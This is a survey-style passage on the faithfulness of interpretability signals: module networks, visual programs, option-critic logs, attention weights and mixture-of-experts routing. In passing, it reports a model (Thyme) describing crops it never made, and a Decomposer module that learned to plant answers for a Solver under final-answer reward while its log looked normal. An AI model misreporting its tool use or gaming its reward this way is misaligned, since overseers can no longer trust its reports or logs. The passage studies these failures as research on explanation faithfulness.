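With text, they trained on questions that needed a maximum or "greater than" and tested on questions that needed a minimum or "less than", supplying the correct programs. Training on module outputs raised the answer score from 32.3 to 78.3. A likely reason is that, without this training, `find` can learn to return the longest touchdown, which does not help when a question needs the shortest. By contrast, the flexible `count` module in the image network has the visual features and may be able to compensate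 for a poor `find`. The results do not conflict, because the datasets and kinds of split differ, but they show that faithful modules do not always generalise better.

The 2021 paper by Gupta and colleagues supports the result for text. "What was the shortest field goal?" and "How many field goals were scored?" both use `find[field goal]`, so the researchers penalised the network if that step gave different outputs for the two questions, without anyone having to mark the correct output. The answer score rose from 70.3 to 73.5, and the faithfulness score, where lower is better, fell from 46.3 to 13.0. These faithfulness scores are much higher than the 2020 ones for similar networks, so they are comparable only with each other. On two sets of questions with unfamiliar program shapes, answer scores rose from 42.1 to 54.7 and from 59.7 to 71.5 when the network had the correct programs.

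However, when the pairs covered only "longest" and "how many" questions, `find` could meet the consistency requirement by returning the longest field goal both times. Adding "shortest" questions made that much harder, and the score on counting questions rose from 43.0 to 58.8.

### Programs that language models write

In newer systems, such as VisProg and ViperGPT (both 2023), a language model writes the program. These two call existing vision models, so the modules are not trained together and one has less opportunity to learn another's task. The survey *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) describes the inspectable steps of such programs as an advantage, but warns that a valid program can still apply plausible logic to irrelevant evidence.

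*Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) includes a manual check of 100 VisProg examples from each of three datasets. Most errors came from the vision models and very few from the programs. In one example, the program correctly included the question of whether a laptop was made of plastic, but the vision module wrongly scored "no" above "yes", 0.69 to 0.30. Here a developer can at least tell from the program which module to check.

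Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *ViUniT* that when visual-programming models answered correctly, the program was wrong 33% of the time. They addressed this with a method similar to software testing. A language model describes new images and the answers a correct program should give, an image generator draws the images, and the program runs on them. This reduced the number of programs that reached correct answers for the wrong reasons by 40%.

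*GeoScope* (2026), a system for questions about very large aerial and satellite images, shows that the quality of a program can have little effect on whether the answer is correct. Its developers judged 60 of its counting programs without looking at the answers, and only 27 expressed everything in the question. A typical faulty program reduced "the parking lot in the lower right" to "the lower right". The system answered 41% of questions correctly when the program expressed the whole question, and 42% when it did not. Substituting handwritten programs changed the number of correct answers by at most two in thirty on each of three tasks, although more individual answers may have changed, since gains and losses can cancel out. A reader could not have used the quality of the program to tell which answers to trust.

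Other vision models learn to crop and enlarge parts of an image while they reason. The name "crop" accurately describes the tool, but it also suggests that the model is examining the relevant part of the picture. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to check the crops models made when they answered correctly on a visual search test. At least one crop showed an object from the question for 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's. A third model, Thyme, often wrote as though it had a cropped image when it had not run the tool, which a module log would have revealed.

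Hou and colleagues then trained their own model, CodeV, with a reward for crops that contained useful evidence. CodeV answered correctly with a relevant crop on 68.0% of the test, against 49.7% for DeepEyes, at the same overall accuracy of 84.8%. Some improvement was likely, because the reward was for nearly the same property that the test measures. The model may also produce a relevant crop without using it to answer. When the researchers replaced CodeV's crops with random ones, its written reasoning changed in 82.7% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 8.9%.

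In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of calling a cropping tool from the effect of the image it returned. They measured how strongly the model preferred the correct answer to its strongest rival before and after a crop, then repeated this with a crop from elsewhere in the image. For DeepEyes, the real crop increased the preference by 0.412 on average and the irrelevant one by 0.359, so the content of the crop accounted for only 0.053. Across four models, between 35% and 73% of runs used the tool without the returned image contributing to the answer, including runs in which the model was nearly certain before the crop. The tests covered only open models and the cropping tool.

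The closest recent parallel to the 2020 failures comes from language models that are given named roles and trained together. In *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026) trained a Decomposer, meant to split a question into smaller ones, with a Solver, meant to answer them, and rewarded only the final answer. Accuracy rose by 31 percentage points, but the share of sub-questions that already contained the answer rose from 0.14 to 0.60, so the Solver was increasingly copying. A module log would have looked the same throughout training, with the Decomposer running first and then the Solver.

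In a second system, a Reader was supposed to answer from a retrieved passage. To test it, the researchers changed passages to imply the opposite answer, for example by placing Mount Diablo in Nevada instead of California. The Reader gave the answer implied by the changed passage 86% of the time before this training and 54% afterwards, barely above the 50.6% expected if it ignored the passages.

Cao and colleagues also found a way to keep the modules in their roles. They compared each model's next-word probabilities with and without its role prompt, and added a penalty for changing that difference during training. The Decomposer stopped planting answers, and on average 86% of the accuracy gain disappeared. The Solver had deliberately been made much weaker than the Decomposer, which increased the incentive to plant answers. The Reader lost far less of its accuracy gain. The method also depends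 on the role prompt working before training starts. The modules of a neural module network don't start with any role behaviour to preserve, so developers have to teach them their roles by marking outputs or pairing questions.

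## Option-critic: sub-policies learned without names

The names given to a neural module network's parts often did not match what the parts had learned. Option-critic, a method for training agents by reinforcement learning, avoids that problem by leaving the parts unnamed. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its policy (the rule by which it picks actions) to collect more reward. Option-critic divides the policy into several sub-policies, called options, and the developers choose only how many. A log of the trained agent therefore contains entries like "option 2 active", and a reader has to work out what option 2 does from the agent's behaviour.

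### What an option is

An option is a sub-policy with rules for starting and stopping, written as a triple (I, π, β). The initiation set I contains the states in which the option can start. The inner policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The termination function β gives the probability that the option ends in each state. Johnson and Weitzenfeld (2025), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots*, give the example of a robot vacuum with one option per room. Each option can start at the door into its room. It then cleans the room and ends at the door to the next.

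The selector is a policy over options. It picks an option, which controls the agent until the option terminates, and then picks again. In *The Option-Critic Architecture*, Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) showed how an agent could learn the selector, the inner policies and the termination functions together, from the task's reward alone. They simplified the problem by letting every option start in any state.

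Training relies on estimates of value, meaning the total future reward the agent can expect, with later rewards usually counting for less. Q(s,o) is the value of running option o from state s, and V(s) is the value of letting the selector choose afresh. If an action turns out better than the option's average in that state, training makes the option more likely to take it. For termination, what matters is the advantage of carrying on:

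A(s,o) = Q(s,o) − V(s)

When this is negative, another option looks better, and training raises the probability that o ends in s.

Bacon and colleagues tested the method on FourRooms, a small grid of four rooms with doorways between them. Options became more likely to end near the doorways, where a person might have put the boundaries. In the video game Seaquest, an agent with two options used one for sequences that included the "up" button and the other for sequences that included "down". Bacon and colleagues called this solution easy to interpret and illustrated it with a module log, a bar showing which option was active at each moment. "Up" and "down" are fair labels for the two options, but the researchers supplied them after watching the agent play, and the labels do not explain why the agent needed to go up. For their main results on four games, the researchers used eight options and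 did not interpret them in a comparable way.

### Why surveys count hierarchies as interpretable

In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) classes hierarchical policies as "inherently understandable", alongside decision trees and sets of rules, because a reader can explain a decision from the policy's form. A hierarchy breaks a task into sub-tasks, and some systems give these readable labels. Saulières adds that researchers originally developed hierarchical reinforcement learning to improve performance and generalisation. Only 12 of the 20 hierarchical works listed in the survey focus on interpretability, and option-critic is not among the 20.

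In an earlier survey, *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022), Krajna, Brcic and colleagues consider hierarchies natural for people, who also build new skills out of old ones, but object that a hierarchical policy explains only the agent's current goal. One of their examples is a robot that handles objects. A high-level agent sets a series of sub-goals for a low-level agent, and a heat map shows which sub-goals the high-level agent values most. According to Krajna and colleagues, the map can show that the robot has learned a good representation of its surroundings, but not exactly why it took an action at a given moment. If the arm moves left on its way to a point above a block, the sub-goal narrows down the possible reasons, but the low-level policy may have gone left to avoid something or out of a bad habit.

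Krajna and colleagues still say the map gives people a sense of security and trust. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, this makes the map plausible, but it isn't evidence that the map is faithful.

### Two ways for options to collapse

Without a correction, options tend to shrink until they last a single step. If the selector always takes the best option, V(s) is the highest Q(s,o), so the advantage of continuing the current option is never positive. Training can then only raise the probability of termination, as Liu and Jing (2026) point out in *When Do Options Help?*. According to Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *The Termination Critic*, another option often looks better only because the value estimates are noisy.

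Bacon and colleagues countered the shrinkage by adding a margin of 0.01 to the advantage. Suppose the current option is worth 0.895 and the best one 0.900. The advantage is −0.005, so training would make the current option more likely to end. The margin raises the advantage to +0.005, so training makes the option less likely to end.

Too large a margin causes the opposite collapse, in which one option runs for most of the task. Johnson and Weitzenfeld varied the margin for a simulated robot with four options in a four-room maze. With no margin, options lasted 1.03 steps on average, and the robot's shortest path to the goal was 31.4 steps. With a margin of 0.01, options lasted about 5 steps and the path was 32.0. At 0.08, options lasted 45.3 steps and the path was 50.4, so a single option covered most of the journey.

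Twelve steps of a log might look like this in each case:

| What the options are doing | Active option at each step |
|---|---|
| Each lasts for several steps | 2 2 2 2 2 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 |
| Each ends after one step | 2 0 1 0 3 2 0 1 3 0 2 1 |
| One has taken over | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 |

The log in the last row has an entropy of zero, so it carries no information about the agent's actions. The log in the middle row has close to the maximum of 2 bits per entry, but the agent is choosing one step at a time, as it would without options. If each option came to represent one action, the log would be a list of actions under other names, like the delivery robot's "swerve left active".

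The single-step collapse can also go unnoticed, because when an option ends and the selector picks the same one again, the log looks like the first row. Johnson and Weitzenfeld built an agent whose options all ended at every step, and relied on the selector's repeated choices to mark out stretches of the path. An engineer would need a log that also records terminations to tell such an agent from one whose options persist.

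### Extra options help even when none of them lasts

The usual evidence for option-critic is that agents with more options reach the goal faster. One explanation is that options let an agent commit to behavior that lasts more than one step, such as crossing a room. Liu and Jing tested this by forcing every option to end at every step, which makes such commitment impossible.

They used a version of FourRooms with 103 cells besides the goal, and a reward of −1 for every move. They trained each kind of agent 350 times, matching the random seeds to compare the agents run by run. After training, they froze the agents and calculated exactly how many steps each would need on average, counting failures as 1,000 steps. They averaged the results over five versions of the grid, which differed in how often a move slipped or threw the agent to a random cell.

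Increasing the number of options from one to eight reduced the expected number of steps from 962.5 to 117.4 with learned termination, and from 963.2 to 122.5 with forced termination at every step. The two kinds of agent also performed similarly with two and four options, and none of the differences between them was statistically distinguishable from zero. The benefit of extra options therefore did not depend on their lasting more than one step.

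Liu and Jing also argue that learned termination should add nothing. Training pushes termination toward a rule that lets an option continue only if it is worth more than the best option the selector could choose. If both parts use the same value estimates, no option can be worth more than the best one, so the rule ends every option at every step. If the selector sometimes tries an option that currently looks worse, the rule can prevent the switch. This can save time when the current option is the right one, but it can also keep the agent on the wrong one.

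When the agents received a reward only at the goal, learned termination reduced the number of steps during the last 100 training episodes by 12% to 24% with two options but increased it by 11% to 37% with eight. Johnson and Weitzenfeld found a clearer benefit in their maze, where agents with learned termination finished learning after about 118,000 steps, against 173,000 for those whose options always ended. The final paths were nearly the same length, at 31.5 and 31.8 steps. Learned termination may therefore speed up training in some settings, but neither study found that it clearly improved final behaviour.

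### Policy necrosis

Liu and Jing attribute the benefit of extra options to a defect in the inner policies, which they call policy necrosis. An option is necrotic in a state if its inner policy has committed to an action that no optimal policy would take in that state. In their FourRooms, these are the actions that do not bring the agent closer to the goal.

This happens because option-critic's original settings make it react strongly to early experience. The learning rate is 0.25, and the "temperature", which controls how random the choice of action is, is only 0.001. The method therefore multiplies each advantage (how much better than average an action looks) by 250 before it affects the choice. Suppose an option starts with four equally likely actions and tries one with an advantage of 0.008. The multiplied figure is 2, so one update raises the action's probability from 0.25 to e²/(e²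 + 3), or about 0.71. An advantage of 0.032 would raise it to about 0.999.

Once an option settles on an action in a state, it rarely tries any other action there, and the updates for the chosen action shrink almost to nothing. The choice is close to arbitrary because early value estimates are poor.

The measurements below come from the version of the grid in which half of all moves throw the agent to a random cell:

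| Options | States where every option is necrotic | States where the selector's top choice is necrotic but another option is not | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0% | 0% | 959.5 |
| 2 | 36.5% | 17.6% | 875.8 |
| 4 | 15.5% | 32.9% | 509.4 |
| 8 | 3.9% | 42.7% | 220.5 |

The average option was necrotic in about 59% of states, whether the agent had one option or eight. Adding options did not improve the individual options, but it made them less likely to all fail in the same state. If eight options failed independently, all of them would be necrotic in 0.594⁸ of states, or about 1.5%. If they always failed in the same states, the figure would be 59%. The measured figure was 3.9%, which is higher than 1.5% because options that train together share some mistakes.

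To fix this, Liu and Jing made the agent take a random action 10% of the time during training, so that it would sometimes discover something better even after an option had committed to a behavior. With this change, agents with one option needed 36.5 steps instead of 963.2. Agents with eight options needed 85.0, so the extra options now made performance worse.

These rates come from a world with only 103 cells. The test for necrosis requires knowing the best actions in every state, which is possible in a world that small but not in most real tasks. Liu and Jing could not measure necrosis in two continuous versions of FourRooms, where neural networks replaced the tables of values. Agents with one option failed in a similar way there, taking 977 and 970 steps, and random actions during training cut this to 299 and 250. One of these versions used a temperature 500 times higher, so the original's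 extreme temperature setting is not the only cause of the failure.

### One state, two log entries

Liu and Jing did not test explanations, so any conclusion about reading a log is an inference from their results. If a log shows option 2 active in the upper left room and option 5 in the lower right, the results suggest that option 2 is active because it happens to have settled on a usable action in those cells, while some of the other options have not. The options would then be more like backups for one another than specialists, although a reader of the log would probably assume that each had learned to handle its own room. The selector does not reliably choose a usable option either. With eight options, its top choice was necrotic in 46.6% of states, usually when a better option was available.

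For example, an agent might be in a cell where only a step to the right leads closer to the goal. Options 2 and 5 have both learned to step right there with a probability of 0.999. The selector assigns option 2 a value of −6.0 and option 5 a value of −6.2, so it normally picks option 2. But Liu and Jing's selector picks an option at random 10% of the time, and on one visit it picks option 5. The log then records 5 instead of 2, but the agent still steps right.

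On that visit, option 5 was active because of a random draw, and option 2 would have led to the same step. If options end at every step, choosing option 2 would have had no later effect either, because the selector's next choice depends only on the cell the agent has reached. But if options persist, option 5 may still be in control in the next cell and turn a different way than option 2 would. An engineer who replays the moment with another option therefore has to follow the agent for more than one step.

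Agreement of this kind is unavoidable in FourRooms. It has only four actions, so in each cell at least two of the eight options must favour the same action, though both may be wrong. But in 38 of the 103 cells, only one action brings the agent closer to the goal, so all the options that are not necrotic there must favour it. In the other 65 cells, two actions do, so two good options can favour different actions and both bring the agent closer.

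The same option can also move the agent right in one cell and up in the next, while the log entry stays the same. To make the entry "option 2 active" informative, an engineer would also need to record the state and check what the other options would have done there.

### A selector that rolls dice

Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) found, before Liu and Jing did, that hierarchy helped for a different reason than its structure suggests. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, they studied four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot had to get through a maze or push blocks. Hierarchical agents performed well, while ordinary agents made almost no progress. In most of their experiments, the hierarchy set target positions for a low-level policy instead of choosing among options.

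One proposed explanation was that decisions such as "go there" are easier to learn from than movements of single joints. To test it, the researchers trained an ordinary agent, with no hierarchy, on 30% data from a hierarchical agent's experience and 70% from its own. It did about as well as the hierarchical agent on three tasks and slightly worse on the fourth, as long as its training added up rewards over several steps. The hierarchical agent had mainly been better at exploring, and an ordinary agent could learn from the hierarchical agent's experience.

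They then built the Switching Ensemble, a system with no learned selector. It had five ordinary agents, each trained to maximise the task's reward, and during training it randomly chose which one would act at regular step intervals. It matched the hierarchical agents on all but one task.

Nachum and colleagues were not studying explanations either, but their ensemble shows how a record of which module was active could mislead. A log of its training would look like the log of an agent with five options, with one active for a while and then another. A reader could easily see a plan in the sequence, although each agent was active only because it had been picked at random.

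Their conclusions cover only a few designs with a fixed interval between high-level choices, and they did not test whether hierarchy helps an agent apply what it has learned to new tasks. They also found that giving each policy its own network improved performance, so dividing the system into parts had some value of its own.

### Predictable endings

Harutyunyan and colleagues addressed option collapse by removing reward from the decision to terminate. Their method, the Termination Critic, trains each option to end in predictable places by lowering the entropy H(X|o), where X is the state in which option o ends. This entropy is zero for an option that always ends in the same doorway. The inner policies still learn from reward.

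"The Termination Critic" tested its method in FourRooms with a goal that moved among eight locations. Most of the resulting options ended in small, distinct regions, while those from a version of option-critic that penalizes switching tended to end either always or never. Agents using the Termination Critic's method also learned better.

A log of such an agent should be more useful, although Harutyunyan and colleagues did not test this with readers. If option 2 nearly always ends at the north doorway, an engineer can label it "go to the north doorway" and check that label against later runs. But the method accepts any predictable ending and tends to settle on places the agent already visits often, so the label would describe where the option leads, not why the agent goes there. The method also affects only when options end, so it does not directly address necrosis. Liu and Jing leave open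 whether their argument against learned termination applies to objectives like this one.

### Sub-tasks that people defined

The log can record more if people define the sub-tasks before training. Han, Dastani and Wang (2024), in *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Automatically Learning to Compose Subtasks*, describe an agent that receives the task's reward only if it brings both coffee and mail to an office. The developers supply three sub-tasks, "coffee", "mail" and "office", and a function that detects when the agent has completed one.

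The low-level policy has a separate reward for each sub-task. While the selected sub-task is "mail", the policy earns 1 for picking up the mail and 0 for anything else. The label therefore describes what training rewarded, unlike a number such as "option 2". The selector chooses a sub-task at every step, based on the current state and an ordered list of completed sub-tasks.

An entry in this agent's log could read "completed: coffee; pursuing: mail". This shows part of the reason the agent is pursuing mail, since it needs both items and already has the coffee. An engineer can easily check the label, because the detection function shows whether the agent went on to collect the mail. The engineer could also test whether the choice mattered by forcing "office" instead and seeing whether the agent leaves without the mail.

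The objection from Krajna and colleagues still applies to single movements, because "pursuing: mail" does not explain why the agent went left round a desk instead of right. The log also does not explain why the agent fetched the coffee first, since the task's reward allows either order.

Defining sub-tasks takes work and can reduce performance. Krajna and colleagues describe a system in which a person had to define the skill for every stage of training. When Johnson and Weitzenfeld set the end points of options by hand, at the doorways and the goal, their robot took about twice as long to learn and its paths were 43.4 steps long instead of 32.4. But they fixed only where the options ended, and the inner policies still learned from the reward for the whole task. Han and colleagues rewarded each sub-task separately, and they report that their agent needed less experience than competing methods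 and that its lead grew as the tasks became harder.

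## Attention weights: the dispute over reading internal scores as reasons

An option-critic log shows one active option at each step. Many neural networks select in a more graded way, using an attention mechanism that gives every part of the input a weight. Developers can save these weights as easily as they save options, and many have presented them as explanations. This practice set off a dispute in 2019, and some of the objections also apply to module logs.

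### How attention works

Suppose a network judges whether a film review is positive. Its encoder turns each word, numbered t, into a vector hₜ, which is a list of numbers. The attention mechanism scores the vectors and converts the scores into weights αₜ, which are positive and add up to 1. The network then adds up the weighted vectors:

h_α = Σ αₜhₜ

A final layer turns this sum into a prediction. If "waste" has a weight of 0.6, a heat map of the review will show the word in a strong colour, and most people will conclude that the network judged the review negative because of it.

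The router in a mixture-of-experts model also produces scores, but for parallel sub-networks called experts instead of words. It scales each chosen expert's output by a routing weight. In both cases, the network used the recorded numbers to compute its output, so it is tempting to read a high number as a reason. The main difference is that ordinary attention gives every word at least a little weight, while a router leaves most experts out.

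### Different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether the words with high attention weights are responsible for the prediction. They trained models to classify film reviews, news articles, tweets and hospital discharge notes, to answer questions about passages, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their main encoder was a BiLSTM, which processes the text in both directions, so each word's vector also contains information about the words around it.

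"Attention is not Explanation" first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word's input, and leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when the word is removed. Agreement was measured with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. On long film reviews, attention had an average τ of about 0.44 with gradients and 0.34 with leave-one-out, compared with 0.07 and 0.06 on posts about baseball. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, agreement with gradients rose to between 0.50 and 0.79, which suggests that the low agreement was partly due to the BiLSTM mixing information across words.

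Jain and Wallace then changed the weights and kept everything else fixed. For one negative review, the model's output was 0.01, where 1 means positive. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed this by only 0.006. They then searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. For this review, they found a set that emphasised "was" instead of "waste" and still gave an output of 0.01. For many texts in every dataset, they found very different weights that gave almost the same prediction.

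For example, suppose a review has three words, and the final layer would score their vectors −4, −4.5 and −5 if it received each one alone. Any weighted average of these scores lies between −5 and −4, which corresponds to a probability between 0.7% and 1.8% that the review is positive. The network will therefore classify the review as negative whichever word has the most weight, just as the delivery robot would have swerved at the planter whichever module was active.

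Changing the weights did change the prediction in some cases, such as when a model concluded from discharge notes that a patient had diabetes. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in these notes are strong evidence of diabetes, and that the predicted probability of diabetes drops when the model gives them too little weight.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with gradients and leave-one-out but objected to the swapped weights. The attention mechanism is trained together with the rest of the network, so the network might never produce the weights that a researcher inserts by hand, as Jain and Wallace had acknowledged. Jain and Wallace had also searched for new weights separately for each text. An average long review has 179 words but the output is a single number, so many sets of weights will unsurprisingly lead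 to the same output. Finding such weights for each text separately does not show that a working model could attend to such different words across a whole dataset.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained baseline models with equal weights on every word. On two news tasks, these did almost as well as models with learned attention (F1 scores of 0.960 against 0.964 and 0.934 against 0.942). Swapping weights on these tasks reveals little about attention, because the models didn't need it. "Attention is not explanation if you don't need it," they write. On the diabetes notes, however, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706.

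For each of the four remaining tasks, they then trained a rival model to match the original's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. The rivals scored about as well as the originals with substantially different weights. But on most tasks, making the weights differ as much as those Jain and Wallace had found for individual texts caused the rivals' predictions to diverge from the originals'.

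In a further test, they used the weights to guide a simpler network that sees each word without its neighbours. The table gives its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
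| Taken from a rival model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights were the best guide on three tasks and nearly tied on the fourth, so they must contain information about which words matter for the task. But a different network made the predictions, so this result is not evidence that the original model relied on those words. The test also used more extreme rivals than those that had matched the originals' scores. On diabetes, the rival in the table scored only 0.690 when it made its own predictions.

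Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention weights count as an explanation depends on the kind of explanation people want, plausible or faithful. If a plausible explanation is enough, finding another one doesn't count against the first, and researchers should ask people whether they find the first one convincing. Wiegreffe and Pinter say their own results should "provide pause" to anyone seeking the one faithful explanation.

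### Which points survive

Jain and Wallace were right in their central warning that high weights do not establish which words were responsible for a prediction. Even models trained as a whole can reach similar predictions with different attention. Their title, "Attention is not Explanation", is too strong, because on some tasks the weights clearly mattered. Wiegreffe and Pinter were also right to demand a baseline and to object to weights that the model could not have produced itself.

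The comparison with gradients now looks weaker. Both teams accepted it, although Jain and Wallace declined to treat gradients as the correct answer. *ICE* (2026) tested attention-based and gradient-based explanations in newer language models. When it deleted words from English texts, 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and method scored below 50% for faithfulness, and most of those 18 used gradients. Some gradient explanations gave the most importance to function words at the start of a sentence and ignored the relevant content. If attention disagrees with a measure like that, attention may not be the one that is wrong.

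Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, avoided this problem by asking only whether the weights reflect the importance of the vectors they multiply, regardless of which words shaped those vectors. According to the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), Serrano and Smith set the highest weight to zero and found that the prediction often stayed the same. Their standard is lower than Jain and Wallace's, so the weights' failure to meet it is more serious.

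### Maps that survive randomization

Researchers had already found similar problems with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, to see whether the maps changed. A map that explains what the network has learned should change, because random weights erase that learning.

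Maps from two methods, Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, did not change. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test. Two other methods gave mixed results. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after Adebayo and colleagues had randomized several blocks of layers, but positive and negative values were scrambled. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorize the labels. Some maps still highlighted plausible parts of the picture. An edge detector, which involves no trained model, produced very similar images.

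*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of these checks depends on the task. Guided Backprop passed when the images contained more than one object and only one of them determined the correct answer. A method can therefore fail on one kind of image and be informative on another, and a convincing picture is not enough to tell which.

The problem extends well beyond images. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which standard brain-scan analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. It collects reports of researchers using many methods to get plausible explanations from untrained, random networks, and recommends routinely running each method on a random network for comparison. It also warns that ablation can mislead when a network has backup pathways.

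### Saliency maps of game-playing agents

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), Atrey, Clary and Jensen collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behavior, but the papers had tested only three with further evidence.

They then ran their own tests. In the game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and people often say that trained agents learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks and aim for it. One agent's saliency map was bright around the tunnel. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways. Instead, the area's brightness depended on where the tunnel was, even when they also moved the ball and paddle.

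In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as prominent on the saliency map as the player's character. When the researchers altered the displayed score, the agent played worse, so the map had highlighted something the agent depended on. But the map stayed almost the same across alterations that harmed the agent's play to different degrees. In a third test, enemies near the player looked more salient to an observer, but the researchers found no substantial relationship between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency.

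Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers use saliency maps to explore hypotheses, then test those hypotheses by changing the game. A developer could likewise use a module log to choose which module to replace first when replaying a failure.

### From explaining with attention to explaining attention

The original dispute was never clearly resolved. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concluded that it had neither proved nor disproved that attention is interpretable. Researchers still use the weights, sometimes with more care. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) offers attention scores over the sentences of a legal case as an explanation, but also checks how predictions change without the highest-scoring sentences. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) found that ten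 language models gave more attention to a false claim on questions they answered wrongly. This association doesn't establish whether the attention caused the mistakes.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested for a causal effect by increasing the attention that small language models paid to articles, prepositions and punctuation. Average attention to these rose by 16% to 24% in the cases they report. The increase had no effect on two models, had mixed effects on a third that came to about zero overall, and may have slightly harmed a fourth. They checked the increase in attention only at short distances, and ran the two Llama models only twice each.

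Other researchers now treat attention as something that needs explaining. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model continued with "Sally" because it attended to the earlier "Sally". The researchers call this "not a useful explanation" because it leaves out why the model attended to that word.

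The researchers broke the attention scores down into interactions between features, which are patterns of activity that researchers can label. Some of the relevant heads used a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed that feature from the scores of a set of heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic aunts' names instead. They had to change many heads at once, probably because other heads compensated when only a few were changed. A small change in attention can therefore have no effect even when attention matters, so the earlier experiments with swapped weights should be read with caution. The method also does not automatically explain why a head gave little attention to the other words.

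The attended word can even be irrelevant. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head that attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a" earlier in the text. Another head had stored information about Zambia at that "a", and the first head responds to places that do not belong together. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. A reader with only the weights and the words could not have worked out why the head attended to "a".

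### What carries over to module logs

A word with a small attention weight can still affect the output, especially if its vector is large. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists taking vector size into account among the proposed fixes. This problem largely disappears when a selector switches modules fully on or off, because a module that is off contributes nothing at that step. If the delivery robot's log shows that docking was off during the swerve, a technician can rule out docking as the direct source of the steering command. Jain and Wallace made a similar exception for attention mechanisms that select a few inputs and discard the rest, because the selected inputs are then responsible "by construction".

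But the technician can rule out docking only for that step. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) points out that a vector inside a network draws on a range of inputs, so the vectors of neighbouring words may still carry information about a discarded word. Similarly, docking may have left the robot at an awkward angle a second earlier, which obstacle avoidance then had to correct.

The objection to artificial weights is also weaker for module logs. There are endless ways to divide attention among 179 words, but only three other modules could have steered the robot, and engineers can try each one. These modules are real parts of the system, though the test may run them in unfamiliar conditions. If docking has only ever run near a charging station, engineers would learn little about how it normally works by running it at full speed on a pavement. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable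 Language Models* (2026) includes this concern in its definition of faithfulness, which requires an explanation to predict the effects of interventions of a kind that the model's training covered.

The other objections apply fully to module logs. Another module might have led to the same action, and "obstacle avoidance active" doesn't explain the selector's choice, just as attention to "Sally" doesn't explain why the model attended there. A single part can also do several jobs. Luger and colleagues studied one attention head that links the two halves of a year such as 1776, the pieces of a long word, and successive line breaks, so no single label would fit it.

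How often a module runs does not measure its importance either. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes a 2019 finding that heads with high weights on neighbouring words were among the least important when researchers removed them. The counterpart to the equal-weights baseline is to let the selector choose at random, as Nachum and colleagues did with their Switching Ensemble. If the delivery robot drove just as well with a random selector, the selector's choices could not explain why it drives well.

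## Mixture-of-experts models: what the chosen experts specialise in

Many current language models contain selectors that make far more choices than the delivery robot's. A mixture-of-experts model splits part of a layer into parallel sub-networks, called experts, and its router picks a few of them for every token (a word or piece of a word). *MoE Routing Testbed* (Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues, 2026) lists Gemini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 as examples. The design is attractive because it saves computation. According to *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026), such a model can use as little as 2% to 15% of its parameters on each input.

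Experts usually develop their roles during training, without developers assigning them. A log identifies the experts only by number, like the options in option-critic. People add labels such as "medical expert" or "code expert" later, after studying which text each expert receives. Readers can't understand a decision from expert numbers without such labels, so any explanation based on the log depends on whether the labels are accurate.

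### How a layer chooses its experts

Inside the model, each token is a vector x, called its hidden state. The router is a table of numbers W with one row per expert. Multiplying W by x gives every expert a score, or logit:

z = Wx

The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

gᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

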